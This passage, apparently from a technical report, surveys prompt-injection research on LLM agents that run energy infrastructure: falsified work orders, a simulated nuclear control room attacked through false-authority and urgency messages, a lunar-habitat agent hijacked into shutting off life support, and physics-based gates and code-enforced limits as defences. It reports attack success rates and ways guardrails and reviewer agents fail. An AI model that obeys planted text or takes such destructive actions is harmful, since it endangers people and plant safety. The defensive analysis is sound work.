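| Falsify | Replace a true value with a false one | 74–97% | 100% | 45% |
| Suppress | Leave out information that belongs in the record | 27–78% | 63% | 5% |
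| Schema break | Change the required format | 61–71% | 46% | 1% |
| Exfiltrate | Reveal information that should stay out of the record | 61–71% | 40% | 2% |
| Override | Ignore part of the original task and do something else | 36–58% | 30% | 0% |

Falsification was the most successful payload in every task, with a 97% success rate in predictive maintenance. The published totals are consistent with 20 trials for each combination of model, task and payload, which would mean 100 falsification trials on maintenance records and three failures. At least 17 of Claude's 20 falsification trials on that task would then have counted as successes, although its average for falsification across tasks was 45%. Of the inputs tested, maintenance work orders are the most similar to what a charging agent would read.

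The 45% may overstate how often Claude accepted a false value, because a program scored each trial by searching the output for a known marker, such as a phrase the planted text told the model to insert. In one procurement trial, Claude used the true price of $11,040 and added a note that it had ignored an instruction to change the price to one cent. A search for the false price would find it in that note and could count the trial as a successful attack.

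In another trial, Claude noticed a confidential reference number in a supplier's document and recommended a review, but the warning it wrote in the record repeated the number. Watson and colleagues conclude that people need to review the outputs even when a model detects the attack.

### Why a false value in a valid record is hard to notice

Software usually checks the form of a record. It can confirm that a work order has every required field and that the power limit is a number between 0 and 11 kW. A false number within that range passes these checks. In the industrial experiment, the format also forbade extra fields, which Watson and colleagues think made the schema-break attacks less effective.

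Falsification also gives the model less reason to object. Watson and colleagues point out that most of their other payloads openly contradict the model's instructions, whereas falsification only tells the model that a value needs correcting. Honest users often make such corrections. The researchers recommend that a document system compare values from several sources before it produces a record.

In the procurement example, the document still contained the true price, so the model could detect the conflict. If an attacker replaced the true price altogether, there would be no conflict to detect, and a model that copied the false price would be doing its task correctly. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a model can detect false data when the true value is missing.

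Suppose one charger at the ten-van depot has a connector that runs hot, and a technician limits the charger to 4 kW until someone can replace the part. Over eight hours, it can deliver 32 of the 44 kWh that its van needs. A planted line in the technician's notes leads the model that writes the work order to record the normal limit of 11 kW instead. The work order has the right charger number and date, and its limit matches that of every other charger at the depot.

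An agent built like EVAgent would pass that limit to its optimiser as the charger's maximum power. The optimiser would then schedule a full charge for the van, at up to 11 kW during the cheapest hours. The checker that Rojas and colleagues describe would flag a 12 kWh shortfall for this van if given the true limit, but nothing if given the false one. The corrupted schedule would therefore look better than the correct one.

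At 11 kW instead of 4 kW, the current is 2.75 times as high and the faulty connector produces about 7.6 times as much heat. The depot's total draw stays below 60 kW, so a limit on site power wouldn't prevent this. A temperature sensor in the connector could prevent it, and so could a 4 kW limit that the technician had set in the charger itself. Watson and colleagues scored only the written record, so the 97% success rate at that stage doesn't measure how often a connector would overheat.

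A false battery reading can also trigger a safety rule needlessly or stop it from working when it is needed. When Purnananda and colleagues had GPT-4o write control code for a home charger, their instructions set a minimum battery level of 20%, below which the code was to prioritize charging whatever the price. They did not test false readings, but if a car with a half-full battery reported 15%, code that followed the rule would charge it during the expensive evening peak. If a car at 15% reported 60%, the code could sell power from a battery it was supposed to protect.

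### No published attack on a charging agent

No published experiment appears to have measured how often attacks succeed against an LLM agent that schedules EV charging. A company may have run such a test privately. The closest published work is the security testing of the agent in *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System*, which schedules a car charger, a washing machine and a dishwasher.

That agent's developers applied three layers of protection to user input. The first accepts at most 20 requests a minute and 200 a day, and rejects any request longer than 150 characters or 30 words. The second is the pattern filter described earlier. The third puts the remaining text between markers and tells the model to treat everything between them as untrusted.

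The developers report that the system rejected synthetic malicious inputs in every category they tried, but they don't give the number of attempts or a success rate. The first two layers act before the model receives anything, so a rejection there doesn't show how the model would have responded. All 75 runs in the main experiment used honest requests. The reported rejections are evidence that the filter worked on its developers' examples, but they don't show how the agent would fare against someone who studied the filter and adapted, as the attackers did in the tests on office agents.

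The 30-word limit makes it harder to enter a long hostile text but does little against intent manipulation, because a false departure time fits within the limit.

The agent can also read the user's working hours from Google Calendar and infer when the car must be ready. Someone who could edit the calendar could move that deadline, bypassing protections that apply to typed requests.

Even without an attack, the agent's use of the calendar needs more testing. The experiment covered a single day, on which the cheapest charging period ended before the calendar's deadline, so the agent never had to choose between a low price and having the car ready on time. To test an attack directly, researchers could start from the same set-up, alter a calendar entry or a maintenance record on a day when those two goals conflict, let the agent schedule a simulated charger, and measure how much energy the car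 still lacked when its driver needed it.

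## A simulated control room under sustained attack

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on LLM agents that control a simulated nuclear plant rather than a charging depot. A team of five agents runs the plant, and an attacker can send them messages over up to ten turns. After each turn, the attacker learns something about the message's effect and can adapt the next one. The attack succeeds if the plant loses one of its essential safety functions.

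### The team, the attacker and the plant

The senior reactor operator has final command. The reactor operator runs the reactor side of the plant, the turbine operator runs the steam side, and a field operator can take only low-impact actions. A safety adviser reviews the others' decisions. In each run, copies of a single language model play all five roles.

The attacker can reach the team through four channels, but cannot operate the controls or write to the team's internal messages. The first channel carries notices and requests from outsiders, and the second carries messages from someone posing as management or maintenance staff. The third carries suppliers' advisories and draft procedures. The fourth carries the output of a compromised auxiliary agent that the operators consult. A depot has rough equivalents in its fault form, dispatchers' messages, charger manuals and negotiations with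 other companies' agents.

After each turn, the attacker receives a short summary. It shows whether the message got through, what blocked it if it didn't, an excerpt of the agents' replies, the number of active alarms, and whether any safety function changed.

The simulator tracks 14 quantities, such as coolant temperature and pressure, and updates them by fixed rules. It uses them to determine the state of six critical safety functions, which include removing heat from the core and containing radioactive material. Each function is intact, degraded or lost, and only a loss counts as a successful attack.

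As in AgentDojo, a program scores the attack, not another language model. Judging the agents' replies would work poorly for a control room, because an agent may send a dangerous command with a calm, well-argued reply, or write an alarming reply without changing anything in the plant. Lee and colleagues also use a judge model to find the turn where a session went wrong, but its scores don't affect the main results.

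### Authority levels and the approval step

A fixed program assigns each action an authority level before the action can affect the plant. The level depends only on the type of action, whether the subsystem is safety-critical, and whether the plant is in a normal, abnormal or emergency state.

| Action | Normal | Abnormal | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor or report | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Minor adjustment, ordinary subsystem | 1 | 2 | 3 |
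| Minor adjustment, safety subsystem | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Major adjustment, safety subsystem | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Overrule the adviser's veto | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bypass a safety subsystem | Refused | Refused | Refused |

Low-impact actions take effect immediately. Higher-impact ones go to a mock human console, a program that approves or rejects them by fixed rules. An action's impact level doesn't depend on how it is worded, so an attacker cannot get a dangerous action treated as low-impact by calling it routine.

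A depot could use a similar scheme, in which the agent may adjust one charger freely but can never change the site limit. The weakness is that the levels apply to one action at a time. *EAIR* (2026), a study of simulated company teams, found that agents could each stay within their approval limits while their combined payments exceeded the organisation's cap. Similarly, ten chargers that are each within their limits can together overload the depot.

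### Results of the replayed attacks

To compare four models fairly, Lee and colleagues replayed the same 149 recorded sessions against each one. A program running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the attacks, which fall into four families: false authority, gradual escalation, urgency, and attempts to extract or exploit hidden information about the system. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

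| Attack family | Sessions | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False authority | 31 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Gradual escalation | 41 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Urgency | 48 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Hidden information | 29 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| All sessions lost | 149 | 17 (11.4%) | 13 (8.7%) | 18 (12.1%) | 17 (11.4%) |

The models' averages are close, but their weaknesses differ. GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.5-35B lost the same number of sessions, yet GPT-5.4 mini did worst against false authority and Qwen3.5-35B did best. For an operator whose agent mostly reads messages from people claiming to be staff, the false-authority row matters more than the average. The counts are too small to choose between the two models, though, since chance could easily produce a gap of seven losses to two in 31 sessions.

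### What the lack of overlap means for mixing models

Fifty of the 149 sessions (33.6%) defeated at least one model, and none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models share almost no vulnerabilities and that model diversity may matter as much as the robustness of any one model.

A comparison with pure chance makes this less striking. If model $m$ loses a share $p_m$ of sessions and the models fail independently, the expected shares are

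$$P(\text{at least one fails}) = 1 - \prod_{m=1}^{4}(1-p_m) \approx 0.37, \qquad P(\text{all fail}) = \prod_{m=1}^{4} p_m \approx 0.00014.$$

The next table extends this calculation to every degree of overlap. The observed counts follow from the published totals for each model.

| Models defeated by the session | Observed sessions | Expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 93.8 |
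| One | 37 | 46.0 |
| Two | 11 | 8.4 |
| Three | 2 | 0.7 |
| Four | 0 | 0.02 |

If the models failed independently at these rates, all four would almost never fail in the same session. The observed failures overlap slightly more than independent failures would, so the lack of a session in which all four failed doesn't suggest that the models have complementary strengths. It is evidence against all four sharing the same weak points. Each model faced each session only once, so some losses may reflect an unlucky run rather than a lasting weakness. Repeating the sessions would distinguish the two.

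The value of mixing models depends on how an operator combines them. If every action needed the agreement of all four, the attacker would not have succeeded in any of these sessions. If a company instead used a different model at each of four depots, an attacker who sent the same messages to all of them would succeed against at least one in about a third of sessions, roughly three times as often as against a single model. However, fewer depots would fail together than if they all used the same model.

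Lee and colleagues present the unanimous panel as an upper bound. They combined the outcomes of four separate teams afterwards rather than having four models vote on the same commands. A unanimous panel can also block a necessary action. In one of the benchmark's accident scenarios, a small coolant leak, the operators are expected to authorise emergency injection of cooling water, and one overcautious panel member could stop them. At a charging depot, a panel's refusal would be less dangerous if the chargers could continue with the last safe schedule.

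Evidence from other tasks suggests that models fail together more often than these four did. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) draws on older reliability research, which found that a redundant system's reliability depends on how often its parts fail at the same time, not on how reliable each part is. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in one dataset, two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so a panel of better models may be less diverse.

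Deliberate attacks can also transfer between models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks that beat the most robust models worked on others 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. Someone trying to defeat a panel could therefore start with its strongest member, though the replayed sessions include no such attempt.

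### Fresh attacks and the effect of guardrails

In a separate experiment, the attack program wrote new messages for each model and adapted them during the session. This experiment covered only GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with 72 planned sessions for each of eight combinations of starting condition, guardrails and adviser. Attacks succeeded in 23.7% of sessions against GPT-5.4 mini, about twice its replay rate, and in 37.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5, about four times its replay rate. Claude Haiku 4.5 therefore did worse than GPT-5.4 mini against new attacks, although it had done better on average against replayed ones.

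Part of the difference comes from adaptation, since a recorded follow-up may make little sense after a different reply. The selection of sessions probably matters too. Almost all breaches came within the first three attacker turns, but the replay set kept only sessions with at least three, so it left out attacks that succeeded in one or two.

The guardrails consist of ten optional layers, including checks on the sender's role and message signatures, a second person's approval for serious actions, a requirement to cite a procedure, and a lock that prevents anyone from suppressing certain alarms. The table gives the attack success rate with all ten layers off and with all ten on.

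| Starting condition | Adviser | GPT-5.4 mini, off → on | Claude Haiku 4.5, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady operation | Absent | 26.4% → 20.8% | 38.2% → 33.3% |
| Steady operation | Present | 18.1% → 1.4% | 33.3% → 43.1% |
| Coolant leak | Absent | 23.6% → 29.2% | 40.8% → 44.4% |
| Coolant leak | Present | 40.3% → 29.2% | 33.3% → 33.3% |

On average, the guardrails lowered attack success by 6.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 mini and raised it by 2.1 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. Lee and colleagues suggest that guardrails act only on output they can classify, such as a formal action request or a procedure citation, and that Claude Haiku 4.5 more often expressed harmful decisions in ordinary prose. This could explain why the guardrails gave Claude Haiku 4.5 little protection, but not why attacks would succeed more often with guardrails on.

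Their figures show that the direction of the effect depends on both the model and the configuration, although they write that it depends on the model alone. Without the adviser, guardrails helped Claude Haiku 4.5 in steady operation and hurt GPT-5.4 mini during the leak.

### The safety adviser and other reviewers

Adding the adviser had the largest effect in steady operation with all guardrails on. Attack success fell from 20.8% to 1.4% for GPT-5.4 mini but rose from 33.3% to 43.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In the logs, the Claude Haiku 4.5 adviser approved many requests from false authorities that the GPT-5.4 mini adviser rejected. Such a safeguard could plausibly do harm, because a commander that would otherwise hesitate may take the adviser's approval as a reason to proceed. An adviser that runs on the same model as the commander is also likely to be fooled by the same message.

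GPT-5.4 mini's fall from 15 successful attacks to one is too large to attribute to chance in a single comparison. Chance could explain Claude Haiku 4.5's rise from 24 to 31 out of 72. The adviser lowered attack success for Claude Haiku 4.5 in the other three combinations, and across all four it lowered the average for both models by about three percentage points. For GPT-5.4 mini, the adviser coincided with a rise from 23.6% to 40.3% during the leak with no guardrails. Lee and colleagues used only one seed and advise confirming the largest effects with more seeds.

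These figures provide little evidence about a binding veto, because the experiments compared having no adviser with having one that could only report. The benchmark also has a mode in which the senior operator can overrule the adviser's veto by giving a reason and another in which the veto is final, but the experiments used neither. One of the ten guardrails is a separate veto channel for the adviser, so it is unclear how much power the adviser had when all ten were on.

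*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested a similar reviewer with no attacker present. Its agents ran a simulated chemical plant through 20 fault scenarios, and in one set-up a second call to the same model reviewed each proposed command. With review, the number of scenarios in which the plant stopped rose from 13 to 15 for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. For GPT-5 nano, it rose from 9 to 11 under one decision schedule and fell from 7 to 6 under another. It stayed at 7 for Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B.

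Fixed checks on evidence, authority and procedure did better in the two cases where the reviewer had made things worse, cutting the stops to 7 for Llama 3.2 3B and to 5 for GPT-5 nano. They made no difference for Mistral 7B, and Qwen3 8B had one more stop. Each combination ran only once, and the fixed checks also made the agent fill in a structured record, which may have improved its choices. Even so, an operator has better grounds for leaving the final decision to fixed rules than to a second copy of the same model.

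### What the tests show about approval

The authority levels and the mock console were active in every control-room run, even with all optional guardrails off, so the experiments don't measure how many attacks either of them stopped. They do show that some attacks succeeded despite both. The rules always refuse a request to suppress certain alarms, yet fresh attacks with that aim ended in the loss of a safety function in 17.2% of sessions for GPT-5.4 mini and 42.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5. If the rules worked as designed, the attacks must have led the team to cause the loss by some other action or by failing to act.

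New attacks aimed at the approval step succeeded in 37.5% and 49.2% of sessions. The console applies the same rules to every request, but a person might get tired, notice that a request makes no sense, or approve it because the explanation sounds convincing. These success rates therefore cannot predict how often a depot manager would approve a harmful schedule.

### How far the results apply to energy and charging sites

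The simulated plant is a simplified model described in text, so the results show whether an attacker can lead a team of agents into issuing harmful commands, but they are not estimates of risk at a real reactor. The percentages don't carry over to chargers either. None of the charging prototypes described earlier has a five-role command team, so a depot agent would have no other agents to mislead it or object to its commands. The test method would carry over better than the percentages, provided a depot version counted undercharged vans as well as overloads.

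Like other fixed attack sets, the replays don't show the worst an attacker could do. The attack program also generated some of the sessions against one "seed" model, so they may exploit that model's weaknesses more than those of other models.

Lee and colleagues count unsafe actions that occur without an attack as baseline behaviour, not as attack successes. They publish no rate for that baseline, so some of the losses might have happened without an attack. The coolant leak doesn't seem to explain most of the losses. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.5-35B together lost 14 of 110 replayed sessions that began in steady operation (12.7%) and 21 of 188 that began with the leak (11.2%).

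Agents often make mistakes in similar tasks even when no one is attacking them. *Failure Modes in LLM Agents for Safety-Critical Procedural Control* tested agents on a 26-step procedure for shutting down and restarting a reactor. Completion was 66.12% for a single agent and 78.46% for a hierarchy of agents, but the hierarchy also failed in ways that the single agent didn't. In one of the chemical-plant scenarios, an agent without a reviewer lowered the target level of a leaking drum. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 when no agent intervened.

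*Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (Habdank, 2026) describes a test in which a single agent ran the life-support equipment of a simulated lunar habitat. The attacker could only add text to a communications feed that the agent had to read. In 38 full-length baseline episodes without an attack, no agent shut down life support. With the attack, the result depended heavily on how the system described the feed. Grok 4.7 shut down life support in all six episodes when the feed was presented as the source of its assignment, and in none of six when the same text appeared as messages from a peer. A depot operator should therefore configure an agent to treat tickets and bulletins as information, with no authority to change its task.

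Habdank also found that in 70 of the 90 attacked episodes with a shutdown, the agent acted before the hostile text had named any equipment. In those episodes, a filter that searches messages for dangerous commands would have found nothing to block before the shutdown. Newer models were safer in one family but not in another. When the feed was presented as a trusted source, GPT-5.6 models shut down life support in 16 of 17 episodes and GPT-6 models in 1 of 33, but Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 both did so every time. The attacks had been refined mainly against older models, so GPT-6 might do worse against attacks written for it. The four models in the control-room replay are smaller systems, and their loss rates could overstate or understate those of the model an operator would install today.

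## Checking commands against a physical model before they run

A physics gate evaluates each command only by its predicted effect on the physical system, so it does not depend on recognising hostile text. A filter that looks for dangerous commands in messages would not have helped in most of the lunar-habitat shutdowns.

### From program monitors to safety shields

The idea comes from computer security. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out which rules one program can enforce by monitoring another as it runs. The monitor has information only about the steps taken so far, so it can enforce rules of the form "this must never happen", called safety properties (summarised in Basin and colleagues, 2012). A 60 kW site limit is one such rule. A requirement that every van be fully charged by morning is harder to enforce, because a monitor that can only block steps cannot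 make a van charge.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted the idea to controllers that learn by trial and error. Their shield either gives the controller a list of safe actions or replaces any unsafe action it chooses. To build a shield, an engineer needs an exact safety rule and a cautious model of the environment, but doesn't need to understand how the controller makes decisions. The approach therefore suits language models, whose reasoning is hard to inspect. Control engineers use the broader term "safety filter" for a program that checks each proposed action independently of the controller and modifies it if necessary (*A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, 2026).

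### How TwinGridShield decides

TwinGridShield is a gate that Rafy designed for agents operating a transmission grid. The agent has no credentials for the equipment and can only propose commands, which the gate checks in two stages. The first stage accepts four types of command and rejects any with missing fields, unknown equipment or numbers outside the permitted range.

| Command | What the agent specifies | What the gate checks |
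|---|---|---|
| Change a generator's output | Generator and power in megawatts | Generator and line limits |
| Open a line | Line number | Whether part of the network is cut off, and line limits |
| Disconnect load | Location and fraction | Limits on total and critical load disconnected |
| Do nothing | Nothing | Whether the present state is within limits |

The second stage applies the command to a copy of the grid's current state and calculates the resulting power flows. It uses the DC power-flow approximation, which engineers apply to alternating-current grids despite its name. The approximation treats voltages as constant and ignores reactive power, which makes the equations linear:

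$$p = A^{\mathsf T} B_\ell A\,\theta, \qquad f = B_\ell A\,\theta.$$

Here $\theta$ lists the voltage angle at each node, $A$ records which nodes each line connects, and $B_\ell$ records how readily each line carries power. The program starts from $p$, the generation minus the load at each node, and solves the left-hand equation for $\theta$. The right-hand equation then gives $f$, the flow on each line.

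A physical model can catch unsafe commands that a format check would miss. Suppose three identical lines connect three nodes in a triangle, and a generator at node 1 supplies 90 MW to a town at node 3. The direct line carries 60 MW, and the route through node 2, which is twice as long, carries 30 MW. If an agent opens the direct line, all 90 MW takes the longer route. That is safe if each line can carry 100 MW, but it overloads the lines if each can carry only 80 MW. The command is identical in both cases, so a format check would give the same result.

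The gate then tests whether the predicted state belongs to $\mathcal S$, the set of safe states. A state is in $\mathcal S$ if it meets four conditions:

- the network is still connected and its equations have a solution;
- the flow on each line $k$ is within that line's rating, $|f_k| \le f_k^{\max}$;
- the output of each generator $g$ is within its range, $p_g^{\min} \le p_g \le p_g^{\max}$;
- the disconnected load is within one limit for all customers and another for critical ones.

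If $\hat F(x_t, a_t)$ is the state that the gate predicts after action $a_t$ in state $x_t$, the release rule is

$$G(x_t, a_t) = \mathbb 1[\text{schema}(a_t)] \cdot \mathbb 1[\hat F(x_t, a_t) \in \mathcal S].$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so the gate releases a command only if it passes both stages. If the command fails either stage, the gate sends nothing to the equipment, lists the limits the command would have broken, and refers the case to a human operator or a separately certified controller.

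The gate also logs every decision. It computes a short code, called a digest, from each record and the previous digest, so altering an old record changes all the later digests. An investigator can detect the alteration by comparing the digests with a trusted copy.

### What the guarantee covers

Rafy proves that no released command takes the grid outside the safe set, under three assumptions:

- every request to the equipment passes through the gate;
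- the equipment executes only the commands that the gate releases;
- the prediction exactly matches what happens to every quantity in the safe set.

Under the first two assumptions, the gate must have released any command that the equipment executes. The gate releases a command only if the predicted state is in the safe set, and under the third assumption the actual state equals the predicted one, so the actual state is also in the safe set. This proof doesn't depend on how the language model behaves, so it holds however cleverly an attacker words the text.

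Most of the difficulty now lies in the third assumption. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) criticises work in control theory whose safety guarantees assume the property they need to prove. Rafy acknowledges that the guarantee depends on the third assumption. It does not cover wrong measurements, outdated information about which lines are connected, effects missing from the model or limits that nobody entered.

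Blocking a command can also be the wrong response. Suppose rising demand has overloaded a line, and the agent proposes a change that would halve the overload. The release rule blocks the command because the predicted state is still outside the safe set, so the line stays just as overloaded until someone else acts.

A check that looks only one step ahead can also pass a command that makes a later violation unavoidable. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must brake long before it reaches the edge. At speed $v$ with maximum braking $u$, the car needs $v^2/(2u)$ to stop, or 40 m at 20 metres per second with braking of 5 metres per second squared. A car 30 m from the edge at that speed hasn't broken any limit yet, but it can no longer stop in time. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes between states that meet the limits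 now and the smaller set of states from which a controller can keep meeting them. TwinGridShield checks only whether a state meets the limits, not whether a controller can keep meeting them from there.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a monitor that checks whether an agent's sequence of tool calls would still follow the rules if a proposed call were added. An operator could use such a monitor to require a new simulation before an agent opens a second line. This would complement a check against a physical model, since calls made in the correct order can still produce an unsafe power flow.

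### The experiment on a 14-node network

Rafy tested the gate on a standard network with 14 nodes, five generators and 20 lines. The published network data contain no usable line ratings, so Rafy set each line's rating at 35% above its normal flow or at 25 MW, whichever was higher. Each of the 1,000 trials varied the demand and presented one command, and half the trials represented an attack.

The proposed commands came from a random generator instead of a language model. It generated an unsafe command with probability 0.84 under attack and 0.06 otherwise. Rafy then passed the same proposals through four systems. The right-hand column of the table is calculated from the published totals.

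| System | Unsafe commands released in 500 attacked trials | Unsafe commands released in 500 other trials |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 421 | 40 |
| Format check | 421 | 40 |
| Text filter | 210 | 40 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 | 0 |

The format check stopped nothing because every unsafe command was correctly formed. The text filter halved the number of unsafe commands in attacked trials, but this partly reflects the set-up, because Rafy labelled the attacks with four styles of injection and the filter recognised the markers of only two. The filter released all 40 unsafe commands in the trials without an attack, since no hostile text accompanied them. These 40 commands best illustrate why an operator might want a gate even if attacks are rare.

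TwinGridShield blocked all 461 unsafe commands and no safe ones. Of the blocked commands, 330 would have overloaded a line, 66 would have cut off part of the network and 65 would have disconnected too much load. The check took less than half a millisecond in 95% of cases, although it would take longer on a larger network.

The perfect score confirms that the software follows its release rule, but not that the rule matches a real grid. The test used the same DC model, limits and data to label commands as unsafe and to determine which ones the gate released, so any disagreement would have been a programming error.

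### When the model of the grid is wrong

In a second, more informative experiment, Rafy left the gate's model unchanged but judged each command against a grid with different loads or lower line ratings. The table gives the unsafe approval rate, the share of truly unsafe commands that the gate let through.

| Size of the error | Load at each node wrong by up to this much | Actual line ratings lower than modelled by this much |
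|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Rating errors did more damage than load errors because they were all in the same direction, whereas load errors at different nodes partly cancelled out. In the triangle example, a gate configured with a rating of 100 MW per line approves opening the direct line, even if the lines can carry only 80 MW.

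The false rejection rate, the share of truly safe commands that the gate blocks, was zero throughout. The rating errors could not cause false rejections, because any command that is safe with the lower true ratings is also safe with the higher modelled ones. A gate that used only 80% of each modelled rating would have caught every unsafe command in the 20% rating test, but it would refuse some safe commands on a grid whose ratings were correct. Rafy regards the choice of margin as operating policy.

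These rates also leave out trials in which the altered grid was outside its limits before the agent acted. At the 20% level, that removed 46 trials with load errors and 159 with rating errors. The load errors were random, whereas an attacker who falsified measurements could choose errors that hide an overload.

### Limits close to the battery

Other filters protect a single battery and need no model of the network. *Large Language Model-Empowered Intelligent Agent for Adaptive Fast-Charging Control of Lithium-Ion Batteries* (Chan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model trained to choose how fast to charge and discharge a simulated battery cell. Fixed rules outside the model cap charging at 1.5C and discharging at 2.0C, where 1C is the current that would fill or empty the cell in an hour. They also set a voltage range of 2.5 to 4.2 volts and stop operation at 60 °C. If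 the model twice fails to produce a readable command, the system charges at 0.2C for a minute.

Chan and colleagues applied the same rules to conventional controllers, and the rules reduced one controller's 2C request to 1.5C. With the language model in control, no recorded temperature exceeded 60 °C, but the voltage sometimes went outside its range, in some configurations more often than with conventional controllers. The rules can cap the current directly, but the voltage depends on how the cell responds while the command runs. Chan and colleagues recommend checking voltage during each action. They also recommend keeping the filter independent of the model and able to reject a command or stop the process.

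Pareek, Masoudi and Dey (2026), in *Merging Large Language Models and Battery Physics*, put a filter between a language model and the speed that a car recommends to its driver. Every five seconds, the model receives the driver's description of the trip and recent battery data, and its output sets a requested current $I_r$. The filter reduces this to

$$I_s = \gamma(V)\, I_r, \qquad 0 \le \gamma(V) \le 1,$$

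where $\gamma$ is 1 when the battery voltage $V$ is well above its minimum and falls towards 0 as the voltage approaches it. Since $\gamma$ depends only on the voltage, no wording can raise it.

In simulations, Pareek and colleagues tried prompts that demanded extremely aggressive driving and one that asked the car to hurry while saving the battery. The recommended speeds stayed close together. These prompts imitate impatient or unclear drivers, not attackers trying to defeat the filter.

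The paper also derives a limit on how far the recommendations can stray, assuming that a small change to the prompt has only a limited effect on the model's output. Prompt injection exploits cases where a small change has a large effect, so this limit offers little reassurance against an attacker. The voltage filter does not rely on that assumption.

Rules this close to the equipment still help when an attacker has corrupted information elsewhere, as with the falsified work order. But a cut-off in one charger has no information about the other nine, so the site also needs its own limit.

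### A limit in the prompt and a limit in code

Purnananda and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write control code for a home charger and put the limits in the prompt. They describe the 7 kW power limit and the 20% minimum battery level as hard constraints, and argue that these force the model to write code that obeys them. Yet their sample feedback to the model lists a discharge below 20% among the faults to correct.

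The final policy printed in the paper also lacks the rule about charging a nearly empty battery at any price. It charges only when electricity costs less than 10 cents per kWh and departure is more than 150 minutes away, assuming the code uses minutes, as the paper's examples do. A car at 15% that leaves in two hours therefore gets no charge, however cheap the electricity. The policy does avoid draining the battery, because it discharges only above 70%. The researchers' hand-written baseline controller enforces its minimum reserve in code.

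Code between the model and the charger can stop a command from reaching the charger, while an instruction in the prompt only changes how likely the model is to issue it. In a test cited by *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), the rate of unauthorised tool calls was 48.5% to 68.5% when only the prompt restricted the agent, and 4.0% to 37.0% when the prompt listed the permitted tools. The rate fell to zero when a program outside the model removed the forbidden tools from the agent's list.

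An agent can lose track of a stated limit without any attack. According to *ContextCov* (2026), agents may break a rule when it conflicts with what they find during the task, or when a long text makes the rule less prominent. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) examines systems that drop constraints when they shorten their history to save space. A charging agent that runs all night could lose its 60 kW limit this way.

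Developers nevertheless leave many simple rules to the model. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, an October 2026 study of agent software, found that programs never checked compliance with 67% of the constraints in their prompts. It counted 268 such constraints, in 27 systems, that ordinary code could have checked.

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) recommends prompts for guiding behaviour and accepts less certain methods for rules too vague to program. It calls for strict enforcement wherever a rule has an exact definition. For example, a depot could reasonably prompt its agent to be considerate to drivers, but the 60 kW limit should be enforced in code that the agent cannot change.

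### The gate at the ten-van depot

A gate at the example depot would hold its own copy of the site limit and predict the chargers' total power draw under each command. If the agent sent one command to run all ten chargers at 11 kW, the gate would predict a draw of 110 kW and block the command because that exceeds the limit.

If the agent sends ten separate commands and the gate updates its prediction after each one, the gate allows five chargers, for a total of 55 kW, and blocks the sixth. But if the gate compares all ten commands with the same snapshot, taken while the chargers were idle, each command appears to add only 11 kW and all of them pass. The gate must therefore count the load from commands that it has released but the meter has not yet registered.

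A gate that protected the local feeder would also need a better electrical model than TwinGridShield's. TwinGridShield's DC approximation assumes constant voltage, so it could not predict that the extra load in the feeder example would pull the voltage below the British limit. *Grounded, Compute-Efficient LLM Policy Agents for Energy-Poverty Equity* (Jadhav and More, 2026) uses a full alternating-current calculation in a simulated local electricity market. A language model sets price limits and subsidies every six hours, and other software trades on behalf of households. A gate adds up the trades at each of 33 nodes. If the totals would break a voltage or line limit, it scales all the trades down by the same factor until they meet the limits.

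The simulation had no violations with the gate and 55 without it. Jadhav and More describe the run without the gate as direct control by the language model, but the only change they report is removing the gate. The 55 violations therefore seem to measure what the market does when nothing checks it. The simulation did not include any attacks on the model.

If a gate scales a command down instead of blocking it, vehicles can still charge. If the depot's gate reduced every charger from 11 to 6 kW, the site would draw exactly 60 kW, each van would receive its 44 kWh in 7 hours and 20 minutes, and the attacker's command would do no harm. If the gate blocked the command, the vans might wait for hours until someone noticed the alert.

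Neither version detects the false request for 5 kWh per van, because the site's power never comes near its limit. A gate at each depot also does not prevent a thousand depots from starting to charge at once, since each gate predicts 60 kW for its own depot and approves it. To prevent that, someone must check the total load, as Jadhav and More do on their simulated feeder. An aggregator could check the total for its own sites, but only the distribution company could check it for every customer on the same part of the network.

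### Random delays, ramp limits and guaranteed energy

Britain already requires chargers to spread out their starts. The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 set a default random delay of up to 600 seconds, with some exceptions, and chargers must be capable of delays of up to 1,800 seconds. If the thousand depots followed the default, their 60 MW of load would start over ten minutes, at an average of 6 MW per minute. Spreading the starts over 30 minutes would reduce the average to 2 MW per minute.

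The rule has two weaknesses as a defence. It requires the maximum delay to be remotely adjustable, so an agent with access to that setting could remove the protection. It also exempts chargers taking part in demand response, as the charger manufacturer myenergi explains in *Smart charge point regulations explained*. Those are the chargers most likely to receive a simultaneous instruction from an aggregator.

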